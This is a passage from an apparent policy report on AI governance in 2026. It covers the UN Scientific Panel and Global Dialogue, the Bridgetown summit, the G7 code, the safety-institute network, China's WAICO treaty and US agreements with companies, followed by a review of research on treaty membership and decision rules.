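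The resolution also created the Global Dialogue, where governments were to discuss the findings. It met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the preliminary report came out, which left officials little time to study the report. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. By comparison, about 120 governments attend IPCC sessions.

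Participants in the Dialogue could hear from the panel, compare national experiences and discuss cooperation. They could not adopt rules or enforce anything, and the Dialogue's only product was a summary by its two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The summary describes recurring themes, such as protecting children and human rights, and giving developing countries more computing power, data and skills.

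Developing countries had wanted the Dialogue to do more. In March 2025 the G77 and China asked for it to lead to policy recommendations and shared frameworks for governance, and the May draft of the resolution provided for a declaration that the General Assembly would adopt. The final resolution instead instructs the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities. Under the resulting bargain, governments do not control the experts' text and have not promised to act on it.

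The proposals in Geneva came from Guterres, who used his opening speech to ask for common minimum standards for the most advanced systems and common ways of testing them (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He also proposed a child safety pledge that would require companies to test a system's effects on children before letting them use it, prevent it from making sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to human help. The meeting had no power to adopt any of these proposals.

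Brookings reports that Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence. They had little choice, since the resolution requires reports that do not prescribe policy. But the resolution would not have ruled out the list of policy options that Bengio had suggested at the Indian summit in February.

Governments and other participants also disagreed about what mattered most. In six months of consultations before the meeting, the organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. A panel with a narrow mandate would have had little to offer many of these governments. The UN panel's broad mandate gives them a reason to read its reports, though they may not act on the parts about safety.

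### A framework within a year

On 23 November 2026 Guterres went further. He and the government of Barbados had called a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, the capital. Concern had spread widely by then. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a UN News story, reports that 135 leaders raised AI at that year's General Assembly, up from three in 2017.

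At the close of the summit, Guterres called on member states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks. He told reporters that protections were fragmented and that governments were too often "playing catch-up", according to the UN News text in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) that he wanted the framework within a year, with credible independent oversight. He also asked countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses so that they could learn from one another. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

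A year is very little time to negotiate a testing regime, which would affect some of the world's most valuable companies. UN members needed 338 days to agree on the terms of a panel that cannot bind anyone. Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol in nine months, but only after years of earlier talks. They might be able to agree on a vague framework by the deadline and leave the difficult parts for later, as they did with the 1979 convention on air pollution.

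The timing is also awkward because Guterres leaves office at the end of December. His successor will have to take up the idea, and member states will have to decide whether to negotiate at all. The most likely occasion is the General Assembly session that starts in September 2027, when the Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact and may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue. The Dialogue is due to meet only once more before then. The panel's members have a mandate until February 2029.

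The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said they had also urged support for an international effort to keep the most advanced models under human control. India and China joined the ozone treaty only after rich countries promised to pay for the switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals. Help with computing power could similarly persuade countries to join a deal on AI safety, but no government has yet offered such an exchange.

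### Who the members work for and how they define AI

Critics doubt that a panel with some industry members can judge the industry. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, some of which are accused of suppressing employees' unfavorable research. The resolution requires members to disclose such ties but does not say when a member must stand aside.

Twelve days before the report came out, the EU asked the co-chairs how they managed conflicts of interest in practice, and said members' employers should have no access to the panel's internal discussions. It also asked how the panel would settle scientific disagreements and show them in the report. Britain had raised largely the same questions in February. After publication, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report had still not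 resolved how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence.

Four members cannot outvote the other 36, and they may know things about advanced systems that are not in published research. Industry engineers helped the ozone treaty's technology panel. Companies also do not appear to have softened the UN panel's conclusions, since the panel criticized how developers train AI agents in its first brief. That is only weak reassurance, because readers cannot see what the panel left out.

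Morse and colleagues proposed stricter rules that would keep anyone with current industry ties off the main expert committee, allow at most three such people in each working group, and hear from companies through a separate advisory council. The panel could also reduce the suspicion without changing its membership by publishing rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion.

Another objection concerns the panel's definition of AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares it with earlier official definitions. In 2019 the OECD described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and that people design to operate with some autonomy. The panel describes "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or designers. Salvaggio fears that governments will copy this language and forget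 that companies decide what to build. He connects the wording with Bengio's warnings about catastrophic risk, which he thinks draw attention to the machines' power and away from the people who make them.

Salvaggio is right that the panel's definition of AI no longer mentions people, but the practical danger seems small. A law can define AI in one article and assign duties to developers in another, as the EU's AI Act does, and that Act's definition does not mention human-defined objectives either. Salvaggio himself quotes a passage in which the panel names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. The panel could easily restore a few words about designers in 2027 and has no obvious reason not to.

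### The country with most of the computers

American opposition is harder to deal with than either complaint. According to panel figures reported by Brookings, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Most of the leading developers are also American.

Letting governments approve the text would probably not have persuaded the United States to support the panel. It had that right in the IPCC and gave it up a month before the vote on the AI panel. Its main objection was that the UN should not be dealing with AI governance at all. It also objected to some procedures, such as how the UN chose the panel's members, and more openness might have answered those objections.

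The American opposition has not been a complete boycott. An adviser from the White House science office spoke in Geneva and emphasized economic growth and AI adoption. Two American academics sit on the panel, the maximum for any country.

The panel can work without the American government, because it reviews existing research and needs nobody's approval to publish. It may find it harder without it to get unpublished information from companies, but the UN had no power to demand this anyway. American absence would be a much more serious problem for the framework that Guterres wants. Other states could agree on how to test advanced models, but they could not make a developer in California submit to the tests before releasing a model at home. If an AI framework copied the Montreal Protocol's two-thirds threshold for taking effect but applied it to computing power, the United States could block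 it alone.

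## Small groups of states on AI: the G7, the network of safety institutes and the Shanghai organization

UN members have not yet decided whether to negotiate a framework on AI, but many governments already work on it in smaller groups. The G7 wrote a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and national AI safety institutes formed a network in 2024. China then proposed its own organization, and 29 states signed the organization's treaty in Shanghai in July 2026. Natorski (2025) observes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most important AI forums. He adds that governments still make the final decisions there, even when companies and campaigners join the discussion.

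### The G7's code of conduct

The leaders of the G7 started the Hiroshima process at their summit there in May 2023. On 30 October they published a voluntary code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI. Developers who follow it look for risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and guard their models against theft. The governments needed only five months, but they were writing advice for companies and took on no duties themselves.

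In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compare fifteen AI bodies and texts and describe the reasoning behind groups like the G7. The members already share a commitment to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and they accept a smaller membership in return for cohesion. They can therefore discuss how developers should behave without first arguing about what AI is for. The Global Partnership on AI, founded in 2020 by a group of mostly advanced economies, went further and defined itself by its members' shared democratic values.

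The code included no way to check who followed it. In February 2025 the OECD opened a scheme in which developers answer a common questionnaire about their practices and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organizations filed the first reports that April, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies. Participation is voluntary, and the OECD does not audit the answers. Regulators and customers can now compare how these companies describe their own work, but they will find it much harder to tell whether any company changed its practices. As with the Helsinki Protocol on sulfur, those that joined may have been the ones already doing what the code recommends.

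Japan sought support outside the G7 through a Friends Group, which 49 countries and regions had joined when it began in May 2024. The G7 had little trouble enlisting other states, probably because members of the group only have to approve of the Hiroshima process's aims. Ho and colleagues had expected a small group to have trouble enlisting the states it left out. A country loses nothing by ignoring the Hiroshima code, whereas governments outside the FATF changed their laws because they feared losing access to finance.

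The Hiroshima process seems to have lost some of its political weight since then. Brookings reports that the reporting scheme was updated in May 2026, around the time of a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. A month later the G7 leaders met at Évian in France, had a working lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies, and adopted nine declarations, none of which mentioned the process. France also involved Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea in the discussions, but these countries had no share in the group's decisions.

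### Ten institutes that compare their tests

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, several governments announced that they intended to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 21 November that year. Its mission statement (2024) lists members from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, along with the European Commission. China is not a member, and Kenya is the only African member.

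*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the members, argues that countries need shared ways to understand advanced AI because companies develop and deploy it across borders, industries and languages. A small group of specialists can work on such methods without waiting for diplomats to agree on what governments should do with the results.

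The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a first joint test around the time of the launch, on Meta's model Llama 3.1. A larger group of members ran two more rounds in 2025, testing models in several languages and then AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. They used these rounds mainly to compare methods. If two laboratories test the same model and get different scores, a government cannot tell whether the model or the test is at fault. The acid rain program EMEP had the same problem with its stations' laboratories.

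In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and adds that Britain became the network's coordinator. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. Removing it from the network's name may have made it easier for the United States to stay while withdrawing from other international work on AI risk.

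The United States was still one of ten members when the network met in Seoul in the summer of 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* presents the network's document on best practice, which came out about 20 months after the network launched. That is slow for ten technical bodies with similar interests. Part of the reason may be that the science of testing is immature, which a smaller or larger membership would not have changed.

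The network has not made any company submit to a test. Its members get access to unreleased models through their own agreements with developers. According to Brookings, the American institute announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and already had them with Anthropic and OpenAI. The network can influence how the institutes use that access. If several large markets adopted the same testing methods, developers elsewhere would have a reason to use them too.

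China has begun seeking partners for similar work. In Geneva in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched an initiative that asks organizations worldwide to pool their tests and their capacity to run them. If the two efforts remain separate, governments may get two sets of results for the same model and have no agreed way to reconcile them.

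### Shanghai: a treaty open to any state

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed a treaty to establish it on 16 July 2026 (Stan 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 members after eight more joined (*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*). It counts 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Members include Brazil, Indonesia, Iran, Pakistan and South Africa. No G7 or EU member is on the list, nor is India.

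Chinese officials and state media present WAICO as faster and more inclusive than existing bodies. 经济日报's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in China's state-run *Economic Daily*, argues that cooperation on AI governance cannot wait and that developing countries are badly underrepresented in it. President Xi Jinping called WAICO an answer to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, says the plan puts into practice governance based on "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit". On this view, the Western groups are too narrow and too concerned with restricting AI, when most countries mainly need access to it.

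In the dispute over the IPCC's timetable, China was among the countries that resisted a faster schedule, and supporters of a slower one also cited wider participation. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a long scientific report takes more of a small ministry's time than a treaty that promises training. But they suggest that how much time a government wants to allow for wide participation depends partly on whether it favors the expected result.

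Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the treaty article by article. Any state may apply to join WAICO, and the treaty sets no criteria, but the Council of member states must approve each application. The Council can meet if two thirds of its members attend. It tries to reach consensus, and if that fails, it can decide by two thirds of the members present and voting. With 38 members, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 of those could pass a decision, which is less than half the membership. No state, including China, has a veto.

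WAICO therefore avoids the consensus rule that has slowed the climate talks. It can also start work once any three states ratify its treaty, without a consumption threshold like the Montreal Protocol's. Its members do not need such a threshold to protect them from acting alone, because the treaty requires them to give up very little.

Magliveras worries that three members would hardly make an organization. Two members could hold a meeting, and he writes that a single vote could carry a decision. The other member would have to abstain, because one vote out of two falls short of the required two thirds. A more practical concern is that the first few members could settle the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of contributions before most of the others have ratified. Later members could change these, but they would need two thirds of the votes.

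China's legislature approved the treaty on 6 November 2026, according to 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), which reprints the decision. China was the first of the then 38 founding members to ratify, so the treaty still needed two more ratifications. WAICO has not yet made any government or company do anything. The treaty limits it to civilian AI and gives it tasks such as matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, coordinating technical standards, and encouraging open-source development.

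### Training places and a visit from the Secretary-General

WAICO's main attraction for poorer states is practical help. Caixin Global reports that China will offer developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, set up cooperation centers with regional blocs such as the African Union and ASEAN, and install its AI weather-warning system in 30 countries. If the G77's 134 members shared the training places equally, each would get only seven or eight a year.

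China has also sought the United Nations' approval. Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing, and Xinhua quotes him as saying the next day, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." The treaty commits WAICO to promoting convergence with the UN's work on AI governance. Guterres's presence gave the organization some standing, but he had no power to endorse it on behalf of UN members, most of which have not joined.

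Membership fees will follow the system of the Universal Postal Union, which sorts countries into contribution classes. The Council may also consider a country's level of development, so poor members could pay little. WAICO can also accept money from companies, individuals and governments if the Council approves and the money does not distort its aims. If Chinese donors made up for the low fees, China would have more influence than its single vote gives it.

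The members' capacity is another limit. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members cover nearly half the world's territory and population, but notes that most have limited technological capabilities. It asks whether the open structure will produce real pluralism or simply spread standards that China has written.

*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Central European research institute CEIAS, collects the views of several outside experts. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 thinks China wants to make its approach to AI, including state control of information, seem normal, and that the organization's members will then promote that approach in more influential forums. He points out that institutions shape practice by training officials and setting technical standards, even if they never adopt a formal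 rule. If he is right, WAICO could have a lot of influence without using its two-thirds vote.

Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, sees WAICO mostly as a "container" for projects that China already runs with individual countries. She also understands why states would join, since American policy on access to advanced models has changed quickly and China may look like the steadier supplier. She adds that WAICO could improve safety by encouraging stricter testing of Chinese models. Studies have found that some leading ones are easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western models, and they are spreading because they are cheap and anyone can download them. Stricter testing through WAICO would reach users whom the Western network does not.

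Her explanation of WAICO's appeal fits the membership better than the idea that states join to declare loyalty. Some governments evidently want what both sides offer and see no need to choose. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of institutes. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, in June 2026 and signed the WAICO treaty three weeks later.

### Scoring fifteen bodies

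Before WAICO existed, Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to place it among its rivals. They coded fifteen AI bodies and texts, including the OECD's principles and the EU's AI Act. One score measures breadth of membership, from 0 for a closed group to 1 for a body open to every state. Another measures institutional machinery from 0 to 5, with a point each for a published charter, a secretariat, a separate budget, voting rules and a clear definition of membership.

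| Breadth of membership | Bodies coded | Machinery scores (out of 5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (universal) | 4 | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2.0 |
| 0.55 to 0.6 | 2 | 2, 2 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 or below | 9 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 3.1 |

The narrower bodies have more machinery on average, as one would expect if a few states can agree more easily on budgets and voting rules. But the sample is small, and the gap depends on the two universal bodies that score 1, both of them Chinese. The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 is only a declaration, and WAICO was still a proposal when the paper appeared in June 2026. The other two universal bodies, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the UN's panel and dialogue, score 3 each, almost the same as the narrower bodies' average.

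WAICO's score is already out of date. The treaty signed that July contains a charter, voting rules and a definition of membership, and it provides for a secretariat and a budget. If WAICO got all five points once these were in place, the universal average would rise to 3.0 and the gap would nearly disappear. The highest score among the narrow bodies is also for the EU AI Act, a law rather than an organization. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that other readers might score individual cases differently and that they did not formally test whether coders would agree.

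More machinery does not mean faster work either. The Bletchley Park summit scores only 2, but it led to an international scientific report within about six months. The Council of Europe's convention on AI scores 4. Governments concluded it in September 2024, and Magliveras found in August 2026 that no state had ratified it.

The coding is more useful for explaining why countries joined WAICO. Each body has a score from 0 to 2 for how much it emphasizes closing the gap between rich and poor countries. Of the eight Western-led bodies, six score 0 and none scores 2, while six of the other seven bodies score 2. A government that mainly wants computing power and trained engineers would find little about either in most of the Western texts.

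Guey and colleagues also predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies, and that it would set no political conditions for joining. Both predictions have held so far. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, because states would sort themselves into two camps. Kenya and Kazakhstan show that members of other Western-led groups, at least, can join WAICO.

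### One government and six companies

The United States has built its own groups while staying out of WAICO and opposing the UN panel. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of computer chips, AI and rare earths. Brookings reports that ten partners, including Argentina, Germany and the EU, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting AI-led growth. The State Department then offered grants, and a shipment-tracking system is to begin with Panama's ports and customs. Like China, the United States is trying to win partners with practical benefits, and its group has little to do with assessing AI's risks.

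The American government has dealt directly with companies on AI risk. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out any licensing requirement.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is narrower than any agreement among states, since it involves one government and a handful of companies. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. As of 5 December, it was too early to say whether the companies would meet either deadline.

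| Step | Who took part | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima summit (May 2023) to code of conduct (October 2023) | G7 | 5 months |
| Code of conduct to OECD reporting scheme (February 2025) | G7 and OECD | 15 months |
| Seoul statement (May 2024) to launch of the institutes' network (November 2024) | Governments in Seoul, then ten members | 6 months |
| Launch of the network to best-practice document (summer 2026) | Ten members | About 20 months |
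| WAICO: proposal (July 2025) to signature (July 2026) | China, then 29 states | 355 days |
| WAICO: signature to China's ratification (November 2026) | China's legislature | 113 days |
| White House accord (September 2026) to first deadline (December 2026) | One government and six companies | 93 days |

The accord's first deadline came quickly because the companies that had to act made the promise themselves, and no other government had to agree. But the commitments are voluntary and do not cover developers in China and elsewhere. Smaller groups of states were not reliably faster. WAICO's 29 founders took 355 days to go from proposal to signed treaty, while all 193 UN members took 338 days to settle the terms of their scientific panel. The comparison is somewhat unfair to WAICO because a treaty usually needs more legal work than a resolution, but its founders also had a host government that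 wanted the organization and was ready to do much of the work.

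## What models, statistics and experiments say about membership

The WAICO treaty and the UN resolution on an AI panel differed in too many ways for a comparison to show how much membership mattered. Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of membership using models that hold everything else fixed, statistics on hundreds of treaties, and experiments.

### The least willing state

In 1980 the political scientist Arild Underdal concluded that joint action will be limited to what is "acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Scholars now call this the law of the least ambitious program. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) traces it to three assumptions: a decision needs the consent of every state it applies to, states judge each option by its expected consequences, and each state cares only about its own payoff.

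Suppose five states each emit 100 units of a pollutant and are negotiating one percentage cut for all. The largest cuts they would accept are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%. Under a consensus rule they agree on 10%, which removes 50 of the 500 units. The result would be the same if the state willing to cut 50% would accept only 11%. Buchanan and Tullock were concerned with the time and effort that agreement takes, but in this example the result would be weak even if the states agreed quickly.

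Consensus is more common in practice than in formal rules. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures from a database of environmental agreements in which unanimity or consensus makes up 47% of the formal decision rules but 79% of the rules that governments actually use. The parties to the ozone treaty, who may vote but have adopted their adjustments by consensus, are therefore typical. Gould (2016), in *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, coded the rules of 219 organizations and found that consensus decision-making had increased widely and abruptly. She argues that consensus makes decisions more opaque. The IPCC's quarrel over whether its minutes should name the countries on each side is an example.

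The least willing state does not always get its way. Underdal later added that a state has a veto only if the others cannot do without it. The Kyoto Protocol took effect without the United States, though it achieved less as a result.

Other governments can also isolate a reluctant state. In the 1980s the European Community negotiated a directive on large combustion plants under unanimity, and Britain was the least ambitious member. According to Hovi and Sprinz, the other members compensated Britain's allies until it had none left, and Britain then made concessions. This adds a diplomatic reason to the domestic ones for Britain's change of policy on acid rain. Talks on catalytic converters, by contrast, stalled over small cars because several governments were reluctant, and the members agreed on an ambitious rule only after moving from unanimity to majority voting.

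### Starting with the willing

Another way to deal with a reluctant state is to leave it out at first. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that agreements that start small tend to become deeper than those that start large. The founders should be the states most willing to cooperate, and they should admit others only as the newcomers' preferences approach their own.

The table applies this idea to the five states, assuming that members decide by consensus and outsiders cut nothing.

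| Largest cuts the members would accept | Common cut | Units removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% | 10% | 50 |
| 20, 30, 40 and 50% | 20% | 80 |
| 30, 40 and 50% | 30% | 90 |
| 40 and 50% | 40% | 80 |
| 50% | 50% | 50 |

The best group has three members. If cleaner technology later makes the fourth state willing to cut by 30%, the three can admit it and remove 120 units. If the fifth also joined, they would remove 150, three times what all five would have removed by starting together.

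Downs, Rocke and Barsoom assumed that members vote, which changes the size of the cuts but leads to the same advice. Under simple majority rule, members adopt the cut that the middle member prefers, so all five states together would adopt 30% and the three keenest alone would adopt 40%. But a state that loses the vote can refuse to sign, and the state that would accept only 10% has no reason to join a treaty that requires 30%.

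The order of admission matters because a consensus rule protects whatever the members have already agreed. Hovi and Sprinz note that the least enthusiastic party can block a new measure, but the most enthusiastic party can block its repeal. For example, any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but none could lift them alone afterwards. A state that joins the three founders therefore cannot bring the 30% cut back down to 20%, but it can stop them from going to 40%. Founders who hope to make deeper cuts should agree on them before admitting others.

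This advice depends heavily on how far apart the states are in what they would accept. If the least willing state would accept 20% instead of 10%, all five together would remove 100 units, more than any smaller group. Finus and Maus reached a similar result in *Modesty may pay*. In their game-theoretic model, modest targets can attract enough extra members to make a treaty more successful, though it still falls short of the best possible outcome. In the model in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, broad, shallow and short-lived agreements produce higher welfare than narrow, deep and long-lived ones, and leave no country worse off.

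The assumption that outsiders do nothing also favors large groups. Several states outside the Helsinki Protocol cut their sulfur emissions about as much as its members did. When outsiders make such cuts anyway, a small group loses less by leaving them out.

### When each state can accept a different cut

In all these calculations, every member must make the same cut. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the conflict between breadth and depth comes from that requirement. If each of the five states instead promises the largest cut it would accept, they remove 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 50 = 150 units from the start. The keenest state has no reason to pollute more when a reluctant one joins.

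In Gilligan's own model, the states bargain over these separate limits. State i would like to emit z_i but emits x_i. Its payoff is −(x_i − z_i)² − Σx_j², where the sum covers the other states. It therefore loses the square of its departure from its preferred level, plus the square of each other state's emissions. One state, chosen at random, proposes a limit for each state it invites. If any invited state refuses, there is no treaty in that round and the bargaining starts again, possibly with another proposer.

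In his example, four states want to emit 1 unit each and a heavy polluter wants to emit 2, so without a treaty they emit 6 in total. The table compares a treaty among all five with one that leaves out the heavy polluter.

| Emissions | All five join | Heavy polluter left out |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the three other ordinary states | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Heavy polluter | 1.34 | 2.00 |
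| Total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

The three ordinary states accept stricter limits when the heavy polluter joins because, in return, it cuts its pollution from 2 to 1.34, which lowers the damage it does to each of them from 4 to about 1.8. The larger treaty therefore requires deeper cuts, even though its least willing member makes the smallest percentage cut.

The heavy polluter would still be better off outside the treaty, where it could benefit from the others' cuts without making any. Its payoff is −0.55 if the others go ahead without it and −0.74 if it joins. Gilligan rules this out by assuming that one refusal stops the treaty for everyone, though he acknowledges that real treaties do not work this way. The ozone treaty needed trade limits and payments because countries could otherwise gain by staying out. It is also only a partial example of separate obligations, since it gave developing countries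 ten extra years but set the same percentage cut for all developed ones. The 1994 sulfur protocol, which won over Britain with separate national targets, fits the model better.

Some agreements must set the same terms for every member. Gilligan mentions the European Community's common tariff on imports, which obliged some members to raise their duties on frozen chicken, and its monetary union, which has one money supply. A summary for policymakers is another example, because 195 governments have to accept the same wording. The argument about the least willing state therefore applies more directly to a negotiated assessment than to many emissions treaties. A printed dissent comes closest to separate terms, since it lets one government disagree without changing the text for the others.

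Broad membership and deep commitments may come into conflict later even where they do not at an agreement's founding. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, on the world trade system, distinguishes the two cases and notes that a body that decides by consensus may become less effective as it admits more members. The founders of the 1947 trade agreement invited many states, including some very protectionist ones, and each could later help block the next round of tariff cuts.

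### What attracts ratifications

If demanding ("deep") treaties deter countries from joining, they should have fewer ratifications. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested this on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols that any country could join. They recorded whether each text contained certain features and counted its ratifications up to 2006, adjusting for how long it had been open and what kind of problem it addressed.

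| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | Yes |

Numerical targets seem to deter some governments. They are associated with about 30% fewer ratifications, but the estimate is imprecise, and the standard error implies a range from about 4% to 49% fewer. Assistance for developing countries is associated with about seven and a half times as many ratifications. The effects multiply in this kind of model, so a treaty with both targets and such assistance should attract roughly five times as many states as one with neither (0.70 × 7.48 = 5.2).

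That figure surely overstates how much financial assistance increases membership. Negotiators offer assistance to developing countries mainly when they want a worldwide treaty, and such a treaty would attract more members than an obscure one even without the money. Still, a positive effect is consistent with the ozone case, where India and China joined after the parties promised funding.

The result for enforcement is less encouraging than it looks because, as Bernauer and colleagues admit, most enforcement clauses in environmental treaties may be little more than nominal, giving governments no reason to fear them. They also point out that the hardest problems may never produce a treaty, so the sample may leave out the cases where depth and participation conflicted most. Ratifications are also a crude measure of participation. The model counts the United States and a small island state equally,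 although the Montreal Protocol's designers cared most about which countries used the most CFCs.

### Voting, output and speed

Treaties are open to new members for decades, but an international organization has to keep taking decisions. In *Decision-making in international organizations*, Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021) studied how an organization's rules affect the number of decisions it takes. They collected the yearly decisions of the main governing bodies of 30 organizations from 1980 to 2011. The European Union takes hundreds of decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen, so raw counts would mostly reflect differences in mandate. To avoid this, they compared each body's output each year with its output in the previous three years and with its average over all earlier years.

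Organizations that moved further toward majority voting increased their output relative to their long-run average. The analysis controls for the number of member states, so the result is not simply due to smaller organizations reaching agreement more easily. Giving outsiders such as scientists, companies and campaign groups more access had no clear effect by itself, but it raised output where majority voting was more extensive. Sommerer and colleagues explain that outsiders can bring expertise, but where every state has a veto, a single state can stop the others from using it.

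A count of decisions does not measure how substantial they are, so an organization may appear more productive because it passes many trivial resolutions. The number of decisions also depends on more than the rules. The Security Council adopted more decisions in the 1990s because the great powers vetoed fewer proposals after the Cold War, although their veto power had not changed. Governments may also give up their vetoes when they already agree more, in which case part of the apparent effect of giving them up is due to that agreement.

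Output is also only an indirect measure of speed. For direct evidence, Sommerer and colleagues cite work on the European Union. Rasmussen and Toshkov found in 2013 that consulting outside groups slowed the EU's decisions, although those groups had no vote. This qualifies the idea that extra participants add little delay if they only supply evidence. But those groups had a stake in the outcome, and weather stations that send data to a common model probably cause less delay. König found in 2007 that governments had gained speed by giving up vetoes and voting among themselves, but lost some of it as the European Parliament's powers grew, because they then needed its consent too.

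Organizations can also save time by limiting debate. Polat's *Constitutions of international organisations* examines the rules of more than 110 organizations and describes a common tension in their founding treaties, which make room for delegates to deliberate but limit how long they may talk. Time limits speed up decisions but may make them worse and less legitimate, because delegates have fewer chances to exchange and challenge information.

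### Whether citizens care how a body decides

The legitimacy that wider participation is supposed to bring is harder to measure than speed. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, ran a survey experiment in four countries. They gave people information about an organization's qualities and then measured how legitimate people considered it. The qualities concerned either its procedure or its performance, and each kind could be democratic, technocratic or fair. Differences in the answers should come from the information, because the groups who read different descriptions should otherwise be similar.

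Both procedure and performance affected people's views of an organization. An inclusive process can therefore improve its standing with the public, but if the results come late, the delay may cancel that gain.

The effect also depended on the organization. Stockholm University's *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations*, a summary of the results, reports that institutional qualities mattered for the Security Council and the IMF but not for the UN climate convention. It suggests that citizens' existing beliefs and cultural conflicts determine what they think of climate bodies. If so, public approval is a poor argument for the consensus rule in climate talks, because learning that every country had a say will not change the minds of people who distrust climate policy.

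A government may also ignore an international body that its voters like, or obey one they have never heard of, as many do with the FATF. The views of officials and other leaders probably affect compliance more than citizens' views do. *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance* (Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg 2021) surveyed 860 members of political and social elites between 2017 and 2019, because such people create, run, defend and contest international organizations. But even a minister who considers a body legitimate may not carry out its decision if that would be expensive.

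### Where the danger begins

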